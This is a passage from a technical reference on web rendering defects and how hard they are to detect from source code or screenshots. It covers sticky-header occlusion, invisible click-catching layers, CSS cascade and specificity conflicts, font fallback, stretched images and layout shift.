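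The usual fix is `scroll-margin-top: 60px` on the headings, which makes the browser stop scrolling 60 pixels earlier. A reader of the source can find the fault only by noticing that this declaration, or a similar one on the root element, is missing. Even if the declaration is there, its value may be too small on a phone, where the header menu can wrap onto a second line.

A screenshot of the page as it first opens can't show this fault. A screenshot taken after the click shows the result, but it looks like any page that someone has scrolled by hand, because a sticky header always covers something. A judge would also need to know that the visitor had clicked to see the prices.

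Lei and colleagues define occlusion in their benchmark as one element covering another because of incorrect `z-index` stacking. The sticky header doesn't fit this definition, and neither does the gold notice over "Garden tools" in the first example of this reference. A higher `z-index` for the heading would only draw it over the bar. Both pages need more space, so a model's occlusion score on the benchmark is weak evidence of how well it would detect these defects.

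### Transparent layers that take clicks

An element with `opacity: 0` is invisible but stays in place, and MDN's *opacity CSS property* notes that it still receives clicks. Developers often use this setting to fade a menu in and out.

```css
.menu       { position: relative; }
.panel      { position: absolute; top: 100%; width: 300px;
              opacity: 0; transition: opacity 0.2s; }
.menu.open .panel { opacity: 1; }
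```

A closed menu's panel of links can stay, invisible, over the part of the page below it. If the "Add to basket" button is there, a visitor who tries to click it may hit an invisible link instead and land on the returns page. The button looks normal, and its code is correct. Adding `visibility: hidden` to the closed panel fixes this because the panel then no longer receives clicks.

Browsers check stacked elements for a click in the reverse of drawing order. Dillo, a small web browser, draws elements from bottom to top and offers a mouse event to them from top to bottom, according to its documentation. The opacity of the top element does not affect this search.

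The closed panel is a stacking error, but it is an interaction defect rather than a rendering-only defect in the sense used here. The page displays correctly, and a screenshot looks the same with or without the panel, but the browser does something the visitor didn't ask for. In the sticky-header case, the browser does what the visitor asked but displays the result badly. The dialog behind the header would be both kinds of defect if its buttons were in the covered strip, since the visitor could neither see nor press them.

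HTMHell's *Top layer troubles* describes another case in which the page looks correct but interaction fails. A short message in a popover appears above an open modal dialog, as the developer intended, but people who use a keyboard or a screen reader can't reach it. Opening a dialog with `showModal()` makes the rest of the page, including the popover, inert, meaning that it doesn't respond to the visitor.

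Lei and colleagues inject a loss of interactivity by disabling a control or giving it `pointer-events: none`, which makes the browser ignore clicks on it. An invisible panel covering the control is harder to find in the code, because the panel is a separate element, while `pointer-events: none` is set on the broken control itself.

A program can find such layers by trying to click. *CookieEnforcer* (2022) explains that Selenium, a tool that operates a browser automatically, can click an element only if it is visible and nothing covers it. A test that presses "Add to basket" would therefore fail with an error if a layer covered the button. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) describes a more thorough probe that clicks nine points in every visible control. The researchers ran it on 94 pages of a code-hosting site and 60 pages of an online shop. They call a control dead if none of the points in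 its box works. They also record whether at least a tenth of the box is inert, which could reveal a layer that covers only one side of a button. A dead control doesn't prove that something covers it, because a failed script can have the same effect.

### What a reader has to trace

Most stacking errors can be deduced from the source, because the painting order is fixed and the declarations that create stacking contexts are in the code. This is difficult because the answer depends on elements with no obvious connection to the fault. To compare two overlapping elements, a reader has to trace both up to their nearest common ancestor and check every ancestor along the way for about a dozen properties. Ten ancestors require about 120 checks, and for each one the reader has to know which of several competing CSS rules applies. Nearly all the checks come out negative, but a single `opacity: 0.99`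 creates a stacking context and reverses which element appears on top.

Developers build modern sites from components, each in its own file, which makes stacking errors harder to find in the code. A dialog's file, for example, doesn't specify where in the page the dialog will appear. The dialog may work on the order page but disappear behind the header on the account page, where someone has put it inside an element that fades in. A reader can deduce the fault from the whole project but not from the dialog's file alone.

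Stacking order matters only if elements overlap, and whether they overlap can depend on things outside the source. In Hallé and Beroual's example of the French page, a reader of the source could have worked out which label would be on top, but would have needed the translation to know that the two would overlap.

Occasionally the stacking order depends on which version of the rules a browser follows. Developers use `container-type` to let an element's contents adapt to its width, and it used to create a stacking context. bfgeek listed this among the property's restrictions in *Weaker form of layout containment for container queries*, and in July 2024 the CSS Working Group decided to remove the requirement behind it. Suppose a white card has this property and contains a decorative shape with `z-index: -1`. Under the old rule, the card is a stacking context, so the shape appears on top of the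 card's background. Under the new rule, the shape belongs to a stacking context further out and disappears behind the card.

Frontend Masters' *Containers & Context* describes running into this difference when Chrome and Firefox had changed but Safari had not, and at first mistaking it for a Safari bug. nielskaspers (2026), proposing a correction to MDN, wrote that all three browsers had since adopted the new rule. MDN's list of what creates a stacking context still includes `container-type`, which is wrong for current browsers.

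## Specificity conflicts and rules that do not apply

Rules that compete in the cascade may be in files that different people wrote, so a reader who finds only one rule may expect the wrong colour, width or opacity.

### How the browser chooses a value

The browser first discards rules that don't apply. According to MDN's *Introduction to the CSS cascade*, a rule applies only if its selector matches the element and any media condition around it, such as a minimum window width, is met. *CSS Cascading and Inheritance Module Level 6*, a draft W3C specification by Etemad, Suzanne and Atkins, lists the criteria below for choosing among the remaining declarations. The browser uses the next criterion only if declarations tie on the previous one.

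1. Origin and importance: the page's styles override the visitor's own, which override the browser's defaults. A declaration marked `!important` overrides ordinary ones, and among important declarations the order of the three origins is reversed.
2. Inline style: a declaration in the element's `style` attribute overrides rules in style sheets.
3. Cascade layer: developers can sort rules into named layers, and later layers override earlier ones.
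4. Specificity: a more specific selector overrides a less specific one.
5. Scope proximity: developers can use `@scope` to confine rules to one part of the page, and the rule whose part begins closest to the element takes precedence.
6. Order of appearance: the last declaration takes precedence.

Components that keep part of the DOM private in a shadow tree add a criterion between the first two. The page's ordinary declarations override the component's, but the component's `!important` declarations override the page's.

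The CSS Working Group's Selectors specification defines specificity as three counts: IDs, then classes, attributes and pseudo-classes (such as `:hover`), then element names and pseudo-elements (such as `::before`). The browser compares the ID counts first and moves to the next count only if they are equal, so one ID outweighs any number of classes.

| Selector | Specificity | What counts |
|---|---|---|
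| `a` | (0,0,1) | An element name |
| `.btn` | (0,1,0) | A class |
| `.card a` | (0,1,1) | A class and an element name |
| `a.btn` | (0,1,1) | The same |
| `.card .btn` | (0,2,0) | Two classes |
| `:where(.card) a` | (0,0,1) | The element name, because `:where()` counts as zero |
| `:is(#menu, .card) a` | (1,0,1) | The ID and the element name |

The selector `:is(#menu, .card) a` has a specificity of (1,0,1) even for a link in a card outside the menu, because `:is()` takes the specificity of its most specific argument. The selector list `#menu a, .card a` matches the same links but gives that link a specificity of only (0,1,1).

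### A blue label on a blue button

This page has a shop's standard button inside a product card.

```html
<style>
  /* buttons.css */
  .btn    { display: inline-block; padding: 8px 16px;
            background: #0057b8; color: white; }

  /* cards.css */
  .card   { background: white; }
  .card a { color: #0057b8; }
</style>
<div class="card">
  <p>Garden hose, 15 metres</p>
  <a class="btn" href="/basket">Add to basket</a>
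</div>
```

The visitor sees a blue rectangle with no visible text. Both `.btn` and `.card a` match the link, and they tie on origin, inline style and layer. The browser takes the text colour from `.card a` because its specificity (0,1,1) is higher than that of `.btn` (0,1,0). It resolves each property separately, and `.card a` sets no background, so the background still comes from `.btn`. The label is now the same blue as the button, and so is the link's underline, which takes the colour of the text.

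Both rules look right when read alone. White text on a blue button is readable, and so are blue links on a white card. The button also works everywhere else on the site, so a developer who tests it on another page finds nothing wrong.

Loading `buttons.css` after `cards.css` doesn't help, because browsers compare specificity before order. Changing `.btn` to `a.btn` gives the two rules equal specificity, so the label becomes white only if `buttons.css` also loads after `cards.css`. Adding the rule `.card .btn { color: white; }` makes the label white in either order. It would fail if the rule in `cards.css` used `:is(#menu, .card) a`, which gets the specificity of the ID `#menu`.

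Another repair is to scope the card's link rule with `@scope (.card) { a { color: #0057b8; } }`. Etemad and colleagues specify that the selector in parentheses adds nothing to the rule's specificity, so the rule has only (0,0,1) and `.btn` overrides it. Scope proximity doesn't matter here because the cascade compares specificity first.

Nested colour schemes can give links the wrong colour. Suppose a dark panel sits inside a light page, and the style sheet sets pale links with `.dark a` and, further down, dark links with `.light a`. A link in the panel matches both selectors, which tie at (0,1,1), so the later rule wins and the link is dark on a dark background. Reversing the rules would break a light panel inside a dark page. With `@scope`, each link takes the colour of the nearest enclosing scheme.

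### Inherited values and shorthand

An element inherits some properties, including text colour, from its parent, but only if no declaration sets the property on the element itself. The specificity of the parent's rule makes no difference. For example, given `#banner { background: navy; color: white; }` and `p { color: #222; }`, a paragraph inside the banner has almost black text on navy, even though the ID selector is more specific than the element selector. Adding `!important` to the banner's colour changes nothing, because the two declarations apply to different elements.

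Shorthand properties can override a value without mentioning it. Etemad, Suzanne and Atkins, in *CSS Cascading and Inheritance Module Level 5*, the preceding version of the specification, explain that a shorthand sets all the properties it covers and gives any omitted ones their initial values. Suppose a later rule adds a star to buttons on sale:

```css
.sale { background: url(star.svg) no-repeat right; }
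```

On an element with `class="btn sale"`, this rule ties with `.btn` on specificity and takes precedence because it comes later. It sets no colour, so the background colour returns to its initial value, `transparent`. The button now has white text on a white card. Writing `class="sale btn"` gives the same result, because "order of appearance" refers to the order of declarations in the CSS, not the order of names in the class attribute.

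### Cascade layers

Layers let a developer decide which group of rules takes precedence without changing any selectors. Rules outside all layers count as a final layer, so they override layered rules regardless of specificity. In an example by Etemad and colleagues, an unlayered rule for `audio` overrides a rule for `audio[controls]` in a layer called "reset", even though the unlayered rule has lower specificity, (0,0,1) against (0,1,1), and comes first in the file.

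The Working Group settled the position of unlayered styles after reconsidering it. One participant in that discussion, logged in W3C's *Reconsider placement of unlayered styles, for better progressive enhancement*, pointed out that older browsers can't see styles that a site has moved into layers. The group has also agreed on a syntax that would let developers choose the position themselves, but KurtCattiSchmidt (2026), in *Allow authors to explicitly place unlayered styles in the cascade layer order*, was still asking whether the group had settled the details of how scripts would access the setting.

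Layers are now common because styling frameworks generate them. Tailwind CSS is a framework of utility classes, each of which usually sets one property, so that `text-white` makes text white. According to Tailwind CSS's *v4 beta*, version 4 puts its output in four real cascade layers, declared in this order:

```css
@layer theme, base, components, utilities;
```

Suppose a site has a link styled as a blue button, with `text-white` for the label, and its own unlayered rule, `a { color: #0057b8; }`. The class has higher specificity, but it is in a layer, and unlayered rules override layered ones, so the label turns blue and disappears. *Order Tailwind Styles in Layers* explains that older versions of Tailwind treated `@layer` as an instruction to the build program, which removed it from the finished CSS. The higher specificity of `text-white` then kept the label white. Upgrading Tailwind can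 therefore hide the label even if nobody has edited the HTML or the site's own rules.

Panda CSS's *Cascade Layers* describes the five default layers of another framework. A site that combines frameworks has to coordinate their layers. MUI is a library of ready-made components, and its *css layers* page tells developers who also use Tailwind 4 to enable MUI's layer option and place its layer between Tailwind's `base` and `components` layers. Without that option, MUI's rules would be unlayered, and a Tailwind utility class on an MUI button could not override them.

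`!important` reverses the precedence of cascade layers. Among important declarations, those in the earliest layer take precedence and unlayered ones have the lowest precedence. For example, a reset layer may contain `[hidden] { display: none !important; }`. If a menu has the `hidden` attribute, a developer can't show it by writing `.menu { display: block !important; }` outside the layers. The two selectors have equal specificity, so without layers the later rule would have applied.

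Layer order depends on where the browser first encounters each layer's name, which may be in another file or inside a media condition. Etemad and colleagues warn about names that first appear inside a media condition, as in this shortened version of their example.

```css
@media (min-width: 480px) {
  @layer layout { .title { font-size: 32px; } }
}
@layer theme, layout;
```

In a wide window, the browser encounters `layout` first, so `theme` overrides it. In a window narrower than 480 pixels, the order is reversed, so `layout` overrides `theme`. If both layers set the colour of a button's label elsewhere, the label could be readable on a desktop and invisible on a phone, although neither colour rule has a condition on the window's width.

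Differences between browsers probably cause few of these faults. *Add CSS Cascade 5 to Reliable CRs* (Zartner, 2025) reported that Chrome and Edge each passed 606 cascade tests, Firefox 626 and Safari 625.

### Invalid declarations and missing classes

A declaration that the browser can't understand never enters the cascade. Etemad, Suzanne and Atkins (2024), in *CSS Cascading and Inheritance Level 6*, require a browser to ignore the entire declaration if any part of its value is invalid. Suppose a developer adds a leaf to the shop's button:

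```css
.btn { background: #0057b8 url(leaf.svg) no-repeat centre;
       color: white; }
```

If a CSS `background` declaration misspells `center` as `centre`, the browser discards the whole declaration, including the valid colour. White text meant for that background is then invisible on a white card. The browser also discards a declaration if it doesn't support a correctly spelt value. If an earlier declaration sets the same property, the browser uses that one instead, so two browsers can show different colours.

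The CSS Working Group explains that if a browser can't parse one selector in a list, it normally treats the whole list as invalid. If a developer lists `.btn` beside a selector that only Firefox understands, other browsers ignore the rule for `.btn` as well. Putting both inside `:is()` can avoid this because the browser then skips only the selector it doesn't recognise, though `:is()` does not accept pseudo-elements.

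Sometimes a class has no effect because its CSS rule doesn't exist. Tailwind scans a project's files for class names and generates CSS only for the names it finds. DevToolbox's *Tailwind CSS v4* notes that Tailwind skips ignored directories, and that developers have to add files outside the project's root folder with an `@source` line. Suppose a shared component outside the root folder hasn't been added, and it contains a link with `class="bg-blue-700 text-white"`. If the main project uses `text-white` but never `bg-blue-700`, Tailwind generates only the rule for `text-white`, and the link has white text without a blue background. A script that assembles the name from "bg-" and a colour can cause the same fault, because the full name doesn't appear in any file.

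### Conflicts without a visible effect

Most conflicts between rules are harmless, since the cascade exists so that one style sheet can adjust another. A conflict is a rendering-only defect only if it produces a visible fault. For example, a card may deliberately replace the standard link colour with a darker one. If `.btn` and `.card a` both set `font-weight: 600`, the browser still has to choose between them, but the page looks the same either way.

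An edit to a style sheet can likewise change nothing on the screen. *DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models notice small visual changes, altered single CSS properties and discarded cases where another declaration hid the change.

The visible effect may also depend on what the visitor does. If `buttons.css` contained `.btn:hover { color: white; }`, with specificity (0,2,0), the missing label would become visible whenever the pointer was over the button. A visitor with a mouse might find the label by accident, while a visitor using a touchscreen might not.

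### Linters and developer tools

A linter can catch the misspelt `centre` if it has a list of the permitted values, but the CSS behind the blue button is valid. Stylelint, a linter for CSS, has a rule that warns when a less specific selector follows a more specific one. The rule compares only selectors with the same ending, so it doesn't compare `.card a` with `.btn`. A linter that reads only CSS also can't determine whether any page has a button inside a card, which is the only case where the two rules conflict.

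Browser developer tools are more useful because they work on the actual page. When a developer selects an element, the tools list the rules that match it, cross out overridden declarations and mark invalid ones. For the blue button, they would show `color: white` crossed out under `.btn`. But crossed-out declarations are normal on any large site, and the developer usually has to notice the blank button before knowing which element to select.

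A program can detect text that is the same colour as its background by reading both computed colours from the browser, but this isn't always reliable either. Etemad and colleagues describe a block of blue text whose first line is made yellow with `::first-line`. If an element on that line has a border set to its text colour, the browser draws the border in yellow, but a script that reads the border's colour gets "blue".

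### Missing style sheets

A source-only judge can deduce that the blue button's label is invisible if it has the HTML and both style sheets. If it has only `buttons.css`, the evidence points to a white label on a blue button, and if it has only `cards.css`, to an ordinary blue link on a white card. Better reasoning can't settle the question in either case, because the missing file might set any colour, declare a layer or contain nothing relevant.

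Complete style sheets may be too long for a model to read at once. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* describes a browser extension that asks small language models to improve a page's CSS. The CSS can be megabytes long, but the window is 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text), with 40% reserved for the answer. The extension therefore scores rules by their likely effect on the page, favouring broad selectors such as `body`, and includes the highest-scoring ones until the space runs out.

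This conveys a site's general style reasonably well, but it can remove the information needed to resolve a conflict. Sorting rules by score loses their original order, which determines which rule wins when specificity is equal. The extension also drops declarations with the values `unset`, `initial` and `revert`, because frameworks use them to clear earlier styles. Suppose `cards.css` contained `.card a { background: unset; }` instead of a text colour. That declaration would remove the button's blue background and leave a white label on a white card. The shortened CSS given to a model would include only the rule for white text on blue.

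## Font fallback and distorted images

A page's HTML and CSS name its fonts and photographs but don't contain them, so reading the source doesn't show how wide the letters are or what proportions the pictures have. The browser gets these dimensions from files it downloads separately or, for some fonts, from the visitor's computer. If a file is missing, arrives late or has different dimensions from those the developer expected, correct HTML and CSS can produce a faulty page.

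### How the browser chooses a font

In this example, a label should fit on one line above a paragraph. "Brand" and "Wide Sans" are invented names.

```html
<style>
  @font-face { font-family: Brand;
               src: url(/fonts/brand.woff2); }
  .label     { width: 200px; height: 24px;
               font: 16px/24px Brand, "Wide Sans", sans-serif; }
</style>
<div class="label">Check delivery estimates</div>
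<p>Orders leave our warehouse within two days.</p>
```

The `@font-face` rule defines a web font, which the browser downloads. Some visitors have the font "Wide Sans" installed. The last entry, `sans-serif`, is a generic family that stands for the browser's default plain font.

The CSS Working Group specifies that the browser chooses a font separately for each character:

1. It takes the first family in the list and looks for it among the page's `@font-face` rules, then among the installed fonts.
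2. Within that family, it picks the face that best matches the requested width, slope and weight.
3. If that face has a glyph (a drawn shape) for the character, the browser uses it.
4. Otherwise it moves to the next family and repeats these steps.
5. If the list runs out, it searches the installed fonts by a method that can differ between browsers.
6. If no font has the character, it shows a missing-glyph symbol, often an empty box.

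One word can therefore contain letters from two fonts. If Brand has no "Ł", a customer called Łukasz sees his initial in Wide Sans and the rest of his name in Brand. The browser doesn't search the other faces of a family for a missing character. If Brand's bold face has no euro sign but its regular face does, the browser normally takes the euro sign in a bold price from the next family.

Font substitution can be a defect even when every letter is readable. Urdu readers expect the sloping nastaliq style, and the Working Group warns against replacing it with naskh, the style of most Arabic text. CSS has a generic family for nastaliq, but on some computers it doesn't match any installed font.

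### Missing and blocked font files

If `brand.woff2` doesn't exist or contains invalid data, the browser treats the Brand family as missing and moves on to Wide Sans. It does this even if the visitor has Brand installed, because a family defined by `@font-face` overrides an installed one with the same name. Without the `@font-face` rule, the browser would use the installed copy, so a designer who has the font installed and forgets to add the rule sees the intended font, while most visitors see a substitute.

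Browsers can also block a font file that exists. They normally refuse a font from another domain unless its server sends an `Access-Control-Allow-Origin` header that permits the page to use it. Because this header is set in the server's configuration, moving fonts to a separate server can break them on every page without any error in the CSS.

Some font failures can be deduced from the code. In `font-family: Brand, "sans-serif"`, the quotation marks make the browser look for a font named "sans-serif", which almost nobody has, instead of using the generic family. If an `@font-face` rule has two `src` declarations, the second overrides the first, so the browser never loads a file listed only in the first. The Working Group also gives the example of a rule that refers to an installed font by its Finnish name, "Arial Lihavoitu". It never matches Arial Bold, even on a computer set to Finnish,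 because browsers compare only the English name when the font has one.

### Late fonts and invisible text

Text can be invisible while its font loads. The `font-display` setting in an `@font-face` rule controls this, and MDN's *font-display* divides the wait into three periods. During the block period, the browser reserves space for the text but draws nothing. During the swap period, it shows the text in a fallback font and replaces it if the web font arrives. In the third period, it keeps the fallback if the web font still hasn't loaded.

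The CSS Working Group recommends these durations, though browsers may use slightly different ones:

| `font-display` | Text may be invisible for | The web font can then replace the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| `block` | About 3 seconds | At any time |
| `swap` | 100 milliseconds or less | At any time |
| `fallback` | 100 milliseconds or less | For about 3 seconds |
| `optional` | A very short time | Never during that visit |

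The default for `font-display` is `auto`, which lets the browser choose, and many browsers do something close to `block`. The label in the example has no such setting, so on a slow connection it could be blank for three seconds. A screenshot taken after one second would show an empty box, and one taken after five would show the text. If the font download fails, the browser must display the text in a fallback font.

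With `font-display: optional`, a visitor may see the fallback font on the first visit and Brand on the next, when the browser has already cached the font file. A developer who has opened the page many times is likely to see only Brand.

Developers can reduce the delay by telling the browser to fetch a font early. *An Empirical Study of Web Visual Flakiness* (Pei, Sohn and Papadakis, 2026), which examines visual faults that come and go between runs, describes a case from the Chromium browser project in which developers used a `preload` link to fix a font that loaded late.

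### The width of a substituted font

Every character has an advance, the horizontal space it takes up on the line. Suppose the characters in the label average 0.50 em in Brand and 0.56 em in Wide Sans. The label has 24 characters, including spaces, and its font size is 16 pixels:

- Brand: 24 × 16 × 0.50 = 192 pixels
- Wide Sans: 24 × 16 × 0.56 = 215 pixels

The label fits the 200-pixel box in Brand but not in Wide Sans, although the difference is less than one pixel per character. In Wide Sans, "estimates" moves to a second line. The box is one line high, so the word spills out of the bottom and can overlap the paragraph about the warehouse. With `white-space: nowrap`, the label would stay on one line and run about 15 pixels past the right edge. Any font whose characters average more than about 0.52 em wide will overflow the box in one of these two ways.

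A developer can shrink the fallback to match:

```css
@font-face { font-family: "Brand Fallback";
             src: local("Wide Sans");
             size-adjust: 89%; }
.label     { font-family: Brand, "Brand Fallback", sans-serif; }
```

The word `local` tells the browser to use an installed font. According to W3C's draft *CSS Fonts Module Level 5*, `size-adjust` scales a font's glyphs and measurements but does not change the computed font size. The percentage is 0.50 divided by 0.56, which reduces the label to about 191 pixels in Wide Sans. web.dev's *CSS size-adjust for @font-face* recommends `size-adjust` to keep the page from shifting when a web font replaces its fallback.

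Fonts also differ in their ascent above the baseline, their descent below it and any extra line gap. These measurements determine the height of a line with `line-height: normal`. Developers can replace them with `ascent-override`, `descent-override` and `line-gap-override`. W3C gives an example with an ascent of 125%, a descent of 25%, no line gap and a `size-adjust` of 96%. Because `size-adjust` also scales the overrides, the ascent becomes 120% of the font size and the descent 24%. At 16 pixels, a normal line is then about 23 pixels high. The overrides wouldn't change the line height in the shop's label, because its CSS already sets that to 24 pixels.

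A separate property, `font-size-adjust`, matches the height of lowercase letters. W3C gives the formula u = (m / m′) × s, where u is the size at which the browser draws the text, m is the desired ratio of lowercase letter height to font size, m′ is the fallback font's own ratio and s is the computed font size. Verdana's ratio is 0.545 and Times's is 0.447, so to match 16-pixel Verdana, the browser draws Times at (0.545 / 0.447) × 16, or about 19.5 pixels. W3C warns that lines of text may overlap if the line height is tight, because the property doesn't increase the line height. The enlarged letters are also wider, so they can cause the kind of overflow that `size-adjust` prevents in the label.

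These adjustments rely on the average advance, so individual words can still differ in width, and a label full of wide letters may still be too long. The "Brand Fallback" rule has no effect for a visitor who doesn't have Wide Sans, because the browser then uses `sans-serif` at its normal size.

### Icon fonts

Some sites draw their icons with a font whose glyphs are pictures. If the font file doesn't load, what the visitor sees depends on how the font encodes each icon.

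The CSS Working Group describes badly designed icon fonts that assign an icon to an unrelated letter, such as a printer to "P". If the browser uses a fallback font, the print button shows a "P" instead. Other icon fonts use private-use characters, which have no standard meaning in Unicode. For these, the browser must use only the fonts named in the `font-family` list. If none of those fonts has the character, the browser must show a missing-glyph symbol, so a toolbar can become a row of identical boxes.

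An icon font can also use ligatures, which replace a sequence of letters with one glyph:

```html
<span class="icon">shopping_cart</span>
```

Without the icon font, the visitor sees the word "shopping_cart" instead of a basket or trolley. If the icon is 24 pixels wide and the fallback font's characters average 0.50 em at a font size of 24 pixels, the 13 characters take up 156 pixels, enough to push a search box out of a narrow header. Someone reading the code who doesn't recognise the icon font could report a stray word on a page that displays the icon correctly.

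### Stretched photographs

A photograph's file stores its intrinsic width and height. W3C's *CSS Images Module Level 3* calls these natural dimensions and explains that the browser combines them with any size in the CSS to determine how large to draw the image. If the CSS sets only the width, the browser can calculate a height that keeps the proportions. If the CSS sets both, it can distort the photograph.

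```html
<style>
  .photo { width: 400px; height: 400px; }
</style>
<img class="photo" src="shed.jpg" alt="Garden shed">
```

Suppose `shed.jpg` is 1,600 pixels wide and 900 high. The browser multiplies its width by 400 / 1,600, or 0.25, and its height by 400 / 900, or about 0.44. This stretches the photograph vertically by a factor of about 1.78 relative to its width. A football 300 pixels across in the original appears 75 pixels wide and 133 high.

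The `object-fit` property controls how an image fills its box. The default is `fill`, which W3C's *CSS Images Module Level 3 CR Test Suite* describes as scaling the height and width independently. Under the definitions in Mozilla Hacks' *Exploring object-fit* (2015), the five values have these effects on the photograph:

| `object-fit` | What appears in the 400 by 400 box |
|---|---|
| `fill` | The whole photograph, stretched |
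| `contain` | The whole photograph at 400 by 225, with an empty strip of 87.5 pixels above and below |
| `cover` | An undistorted picture that fills the box, with 44% of the photograph's width cropped |
| `none` | The middle 400 by 400 pixels of the photograph at full size |
| `scale-down` | The same as `contain`, because that is smaller than `none` |

Developers often choose `cover`, which works well for a photograph of a shed in the middle of a lawn but crops out the people at both ends of a team photograph. The CSS is the same in both cases, so a reader needs to know what is in the picture to tell whether the crop is a fault.

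### Width and height attributes

HTML also lets developers put an image's dimensions in its tag. These attributes can cause stretching if the CSS changes only one of them:

```html
<style>
  body { margin: 0; }
  img  { max-width: 100%; }
</style>
<img src="shed.jpg" width="1600" height="900" alt="Garden shed">
```

In a 375-pixel window, `max-width` reduces the width to 375 pixels, but the height stays at 900. The correct height is about 211, so the shed is more than four times too tall. In a window at least 1,600 pixels wide, it looks normal. Adding `height: auto` to the `img` rule fixes the page. A reader who knows the window's width can deduce this defect, provided that the attributes match the file.

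With `height: auto`, the browser calculates a provisional aspect ratio from the `width` and `height` attributes. Archibald explains in *Avoiding &lt;img&gt; layout shifts* that once the file's real proportions are available, the browser uses those instead. If a developer writes `width="4" height="3"` for a 16:9 photograph, the browser initially reserves a space of the wrong shape, but the loaded picture isn't distorted.

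The CSS declaration `aspect-ratio: 4 / 3`, combined with `width: 100%`, keeps an image's box at 4:3 and stretches a 16:9 photograph vertically by a factor of 1.33. Writing `aspect-ratio: auto 4 / 3` gives the file's proportions priority once they are available. Omitting `auto` can therefore distort an image, but only if the file isn't 4:3.

### Images in flex containers

A flex row can stretch an image even if the CSS sets only its width.

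```html
<style>
  .offer     { display: flex; gap: 16px; }
  .offer img { width: 160px; }
</style>
<div class="offer">
  <img src="shed.jpg" alt="Garden shed">
  <p>(a long description of the shed)</p>
</div>
```

At a width of 160 pixels, the photograph should be 90 pixels high. But by default, a flex row stretches items without a set height to the height of the row. If the description and its margins take up 240 pixels of height, the photograph becomes 160 by 240 pixels, 2.67 times its correct height. Adding `align-self: flex-start` to the image prevents this.

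W3C's *CSS Box Sizing Module Level 4* (2020) notes that a preferred aspect ratio affects a box's size only if at least one dimension is automatic. The photograph's height is automatic in the CSS, but the flex row replaces that height with the row's own. A reader who overlooks this may expect the photograph to keep its proportions.

The length of the description determines how badly the photograph stretches. If the description takes up 90 pixels or less, the photograph looks right, so a developer who tests the layout with one short sentence may not notice the fault. If the real descriptions come from a database, the source code and the photograph's dimensions are not enough to determine whether the photograph will be distorted or by how much.

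### Missing images and invented addresses

If the browser can't load an image, it usually shows the text in the `alt` attribute, a broken-image icon or both. If neither the tag nor the CSS sets dimensions, the image's space may also shrink to fit that text. A missing background image is less obvious because the browser leaves it out. White text placed over a dark photograph may then be unreadable against a white page.

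A reader can find some broken addresses by checking the code against a list of the project's files. Many servers distinguish capital from lowercase letters, so `Shed.jpg` fails if the file is `shed.jpg`, although the same page may work on the developer's own computer. The same relative address can also lead to different places depending on which file contains it. In a page at the root of a site, `src="images/shed.jpg"` leads to `/images/shed.jpg`. In a style sheet at `/css/site.css`, `url(images/shed.jpg)` leads to `/css/images/shed.jpg`, because the browser resolves the address relative to the style sheet.

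Addresses on other servers are harder to check. A language model asked to write a shop page may have no photographs to use, and it can make up an address that follows the pattern of a real photo library:

```html
<img src="https://photos.example.com/1600x900/garden-shed-4821.jpg"
     alt="Garden shed">
```

The image address has a plausible domain, size, subject and number, but the file may not exist. A made-up number could also lead to a real photograph of something else, so a page selling a shed might show a bicycle. Requesting the address can reveal that the file is missing, but a person or program has to inspect the picture to tell whether it is the wrong one. Even a correct address can stop working if the library deletes or renames the photograph.

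### Layout shift

Text that moves while a page loads can make visitors lose their place or press the wrong button. Archibald explains that, by default, an image takes up no space until the browser has loaded enough of it to know its dimensions. If the shed photograph appears at 400 by 225 pixels, everything below it moves down 225 pixels.

Correct `width` and `height` attributes, combined with `height: auto` in the CSS, keep the text below an image from moving when the image loads, because the browser can reserve the right space before the file arrives. If the attributes give a 4:3 ratio for a 16:9 image displayed 400 pixels wide, the browser reserves a height of 300 pixels and then reduces it to 225, so the text below moves up by 75 pixels.

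A page can also offer differently shaped images for phones and desktops. WHATWG's *Embedded content*, part of the HTML standard, lets each version have its own dimensions, but Archibald found that Firefox used the default image's dimensions for every version. In his example, the default is 800 by 547 pixels and the alternative is 1,000 by 614. If the alternative is displayed 375 pixels wide, Firefox would reserve about 256 pixels of height, although the image needs only 230.

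Fonts cause smaller shifts. If a paragraph takes five lines in the fallback font and four in the web font, the text below moves up by one line when the web font loads. The `optional` setting avoids this movement by keeping the fallback for the whole visit.

A person watching the page can see layout shift, but a single screenshot can't show movement. A screenshot taken before the photograph loads has a gap or no image, and one taken afterwards may look perfect. To detect the shift, a judge needs at least two screenshots or the positions of the elements at two times.

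### Warning signs in the source

Most of these defects can't be determined from the code alone because they depend on the font and image files, the visitor's computer or the state of the network. A reader with the whole project could get the photograph's dimensions and the advance widths of Brand's letters from the files, but still wouldn't know the visitor's installed fonts, which the CSS Working Group leaves "explicitly undefined", or the speed of the connection.

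The code does give some warnings:

| In the source | Possible defect | What the reader still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| A font name with no `@font-face` rule | A substituted font | Whether visitors have the font installed |
| A font file on another domain | A substituted font | Whether that server permits its use |
| A label that only just fits its box | Wrapped or spilling text | The width of the fallback font |
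| Both dimensions set on an image, without `object-fit` | Stretching | The proportions of the file |
| An image in a flex row with only its width set | Stretching | The height of the row |
| An image without `width` and `height` attributes | Layout shift | Whether the CSS reserves the space |

These signs are also common on pages that render correctly. For example, a site may set every profile picture to 48 by 48 pixels without `object-fit`, and the pictures won't be distorted if the site crops them to squares on upload.

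A script can answer some of these questions by comparing an image's natural dimensions with its size on the page. For the shed, the aspect ratio would be 1.78 in the file and 1 on the screen. The script would also have to check `object-fit`, because the box is square whether the browser stretches the picture or crops it.

Computed style is less useful for fonts. Its `font-family` value is the list from the CSS, so it contains Brand even if the browser rendered every letter in Wide Sans. The width of the rendered text is better evidence, since a label that measures 215 pixels instead of 192 probably isn't in Brand.

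A screenshot shows a page in the fonts installed on the computer that took it. Automated tests often run on servers with few installed fonts, where a page may look worse than it does for most visitors. The page may look better than it does for most visitors on a designer's computer, which may have every font the page specifies.

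## Text that is present but invisible

Text can be unreadable even if its font has loaded and the words fit their box. Text is accidentally invisible when it is in the DOM and the author meant people to read it, but sighted visitors can't. The label on the blue button was an example, and text that stays blank while its font loads is a temporary one. A test that only searches the DOM for "Add to basket" would pass in either case.

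### The WCAG contrast ratio

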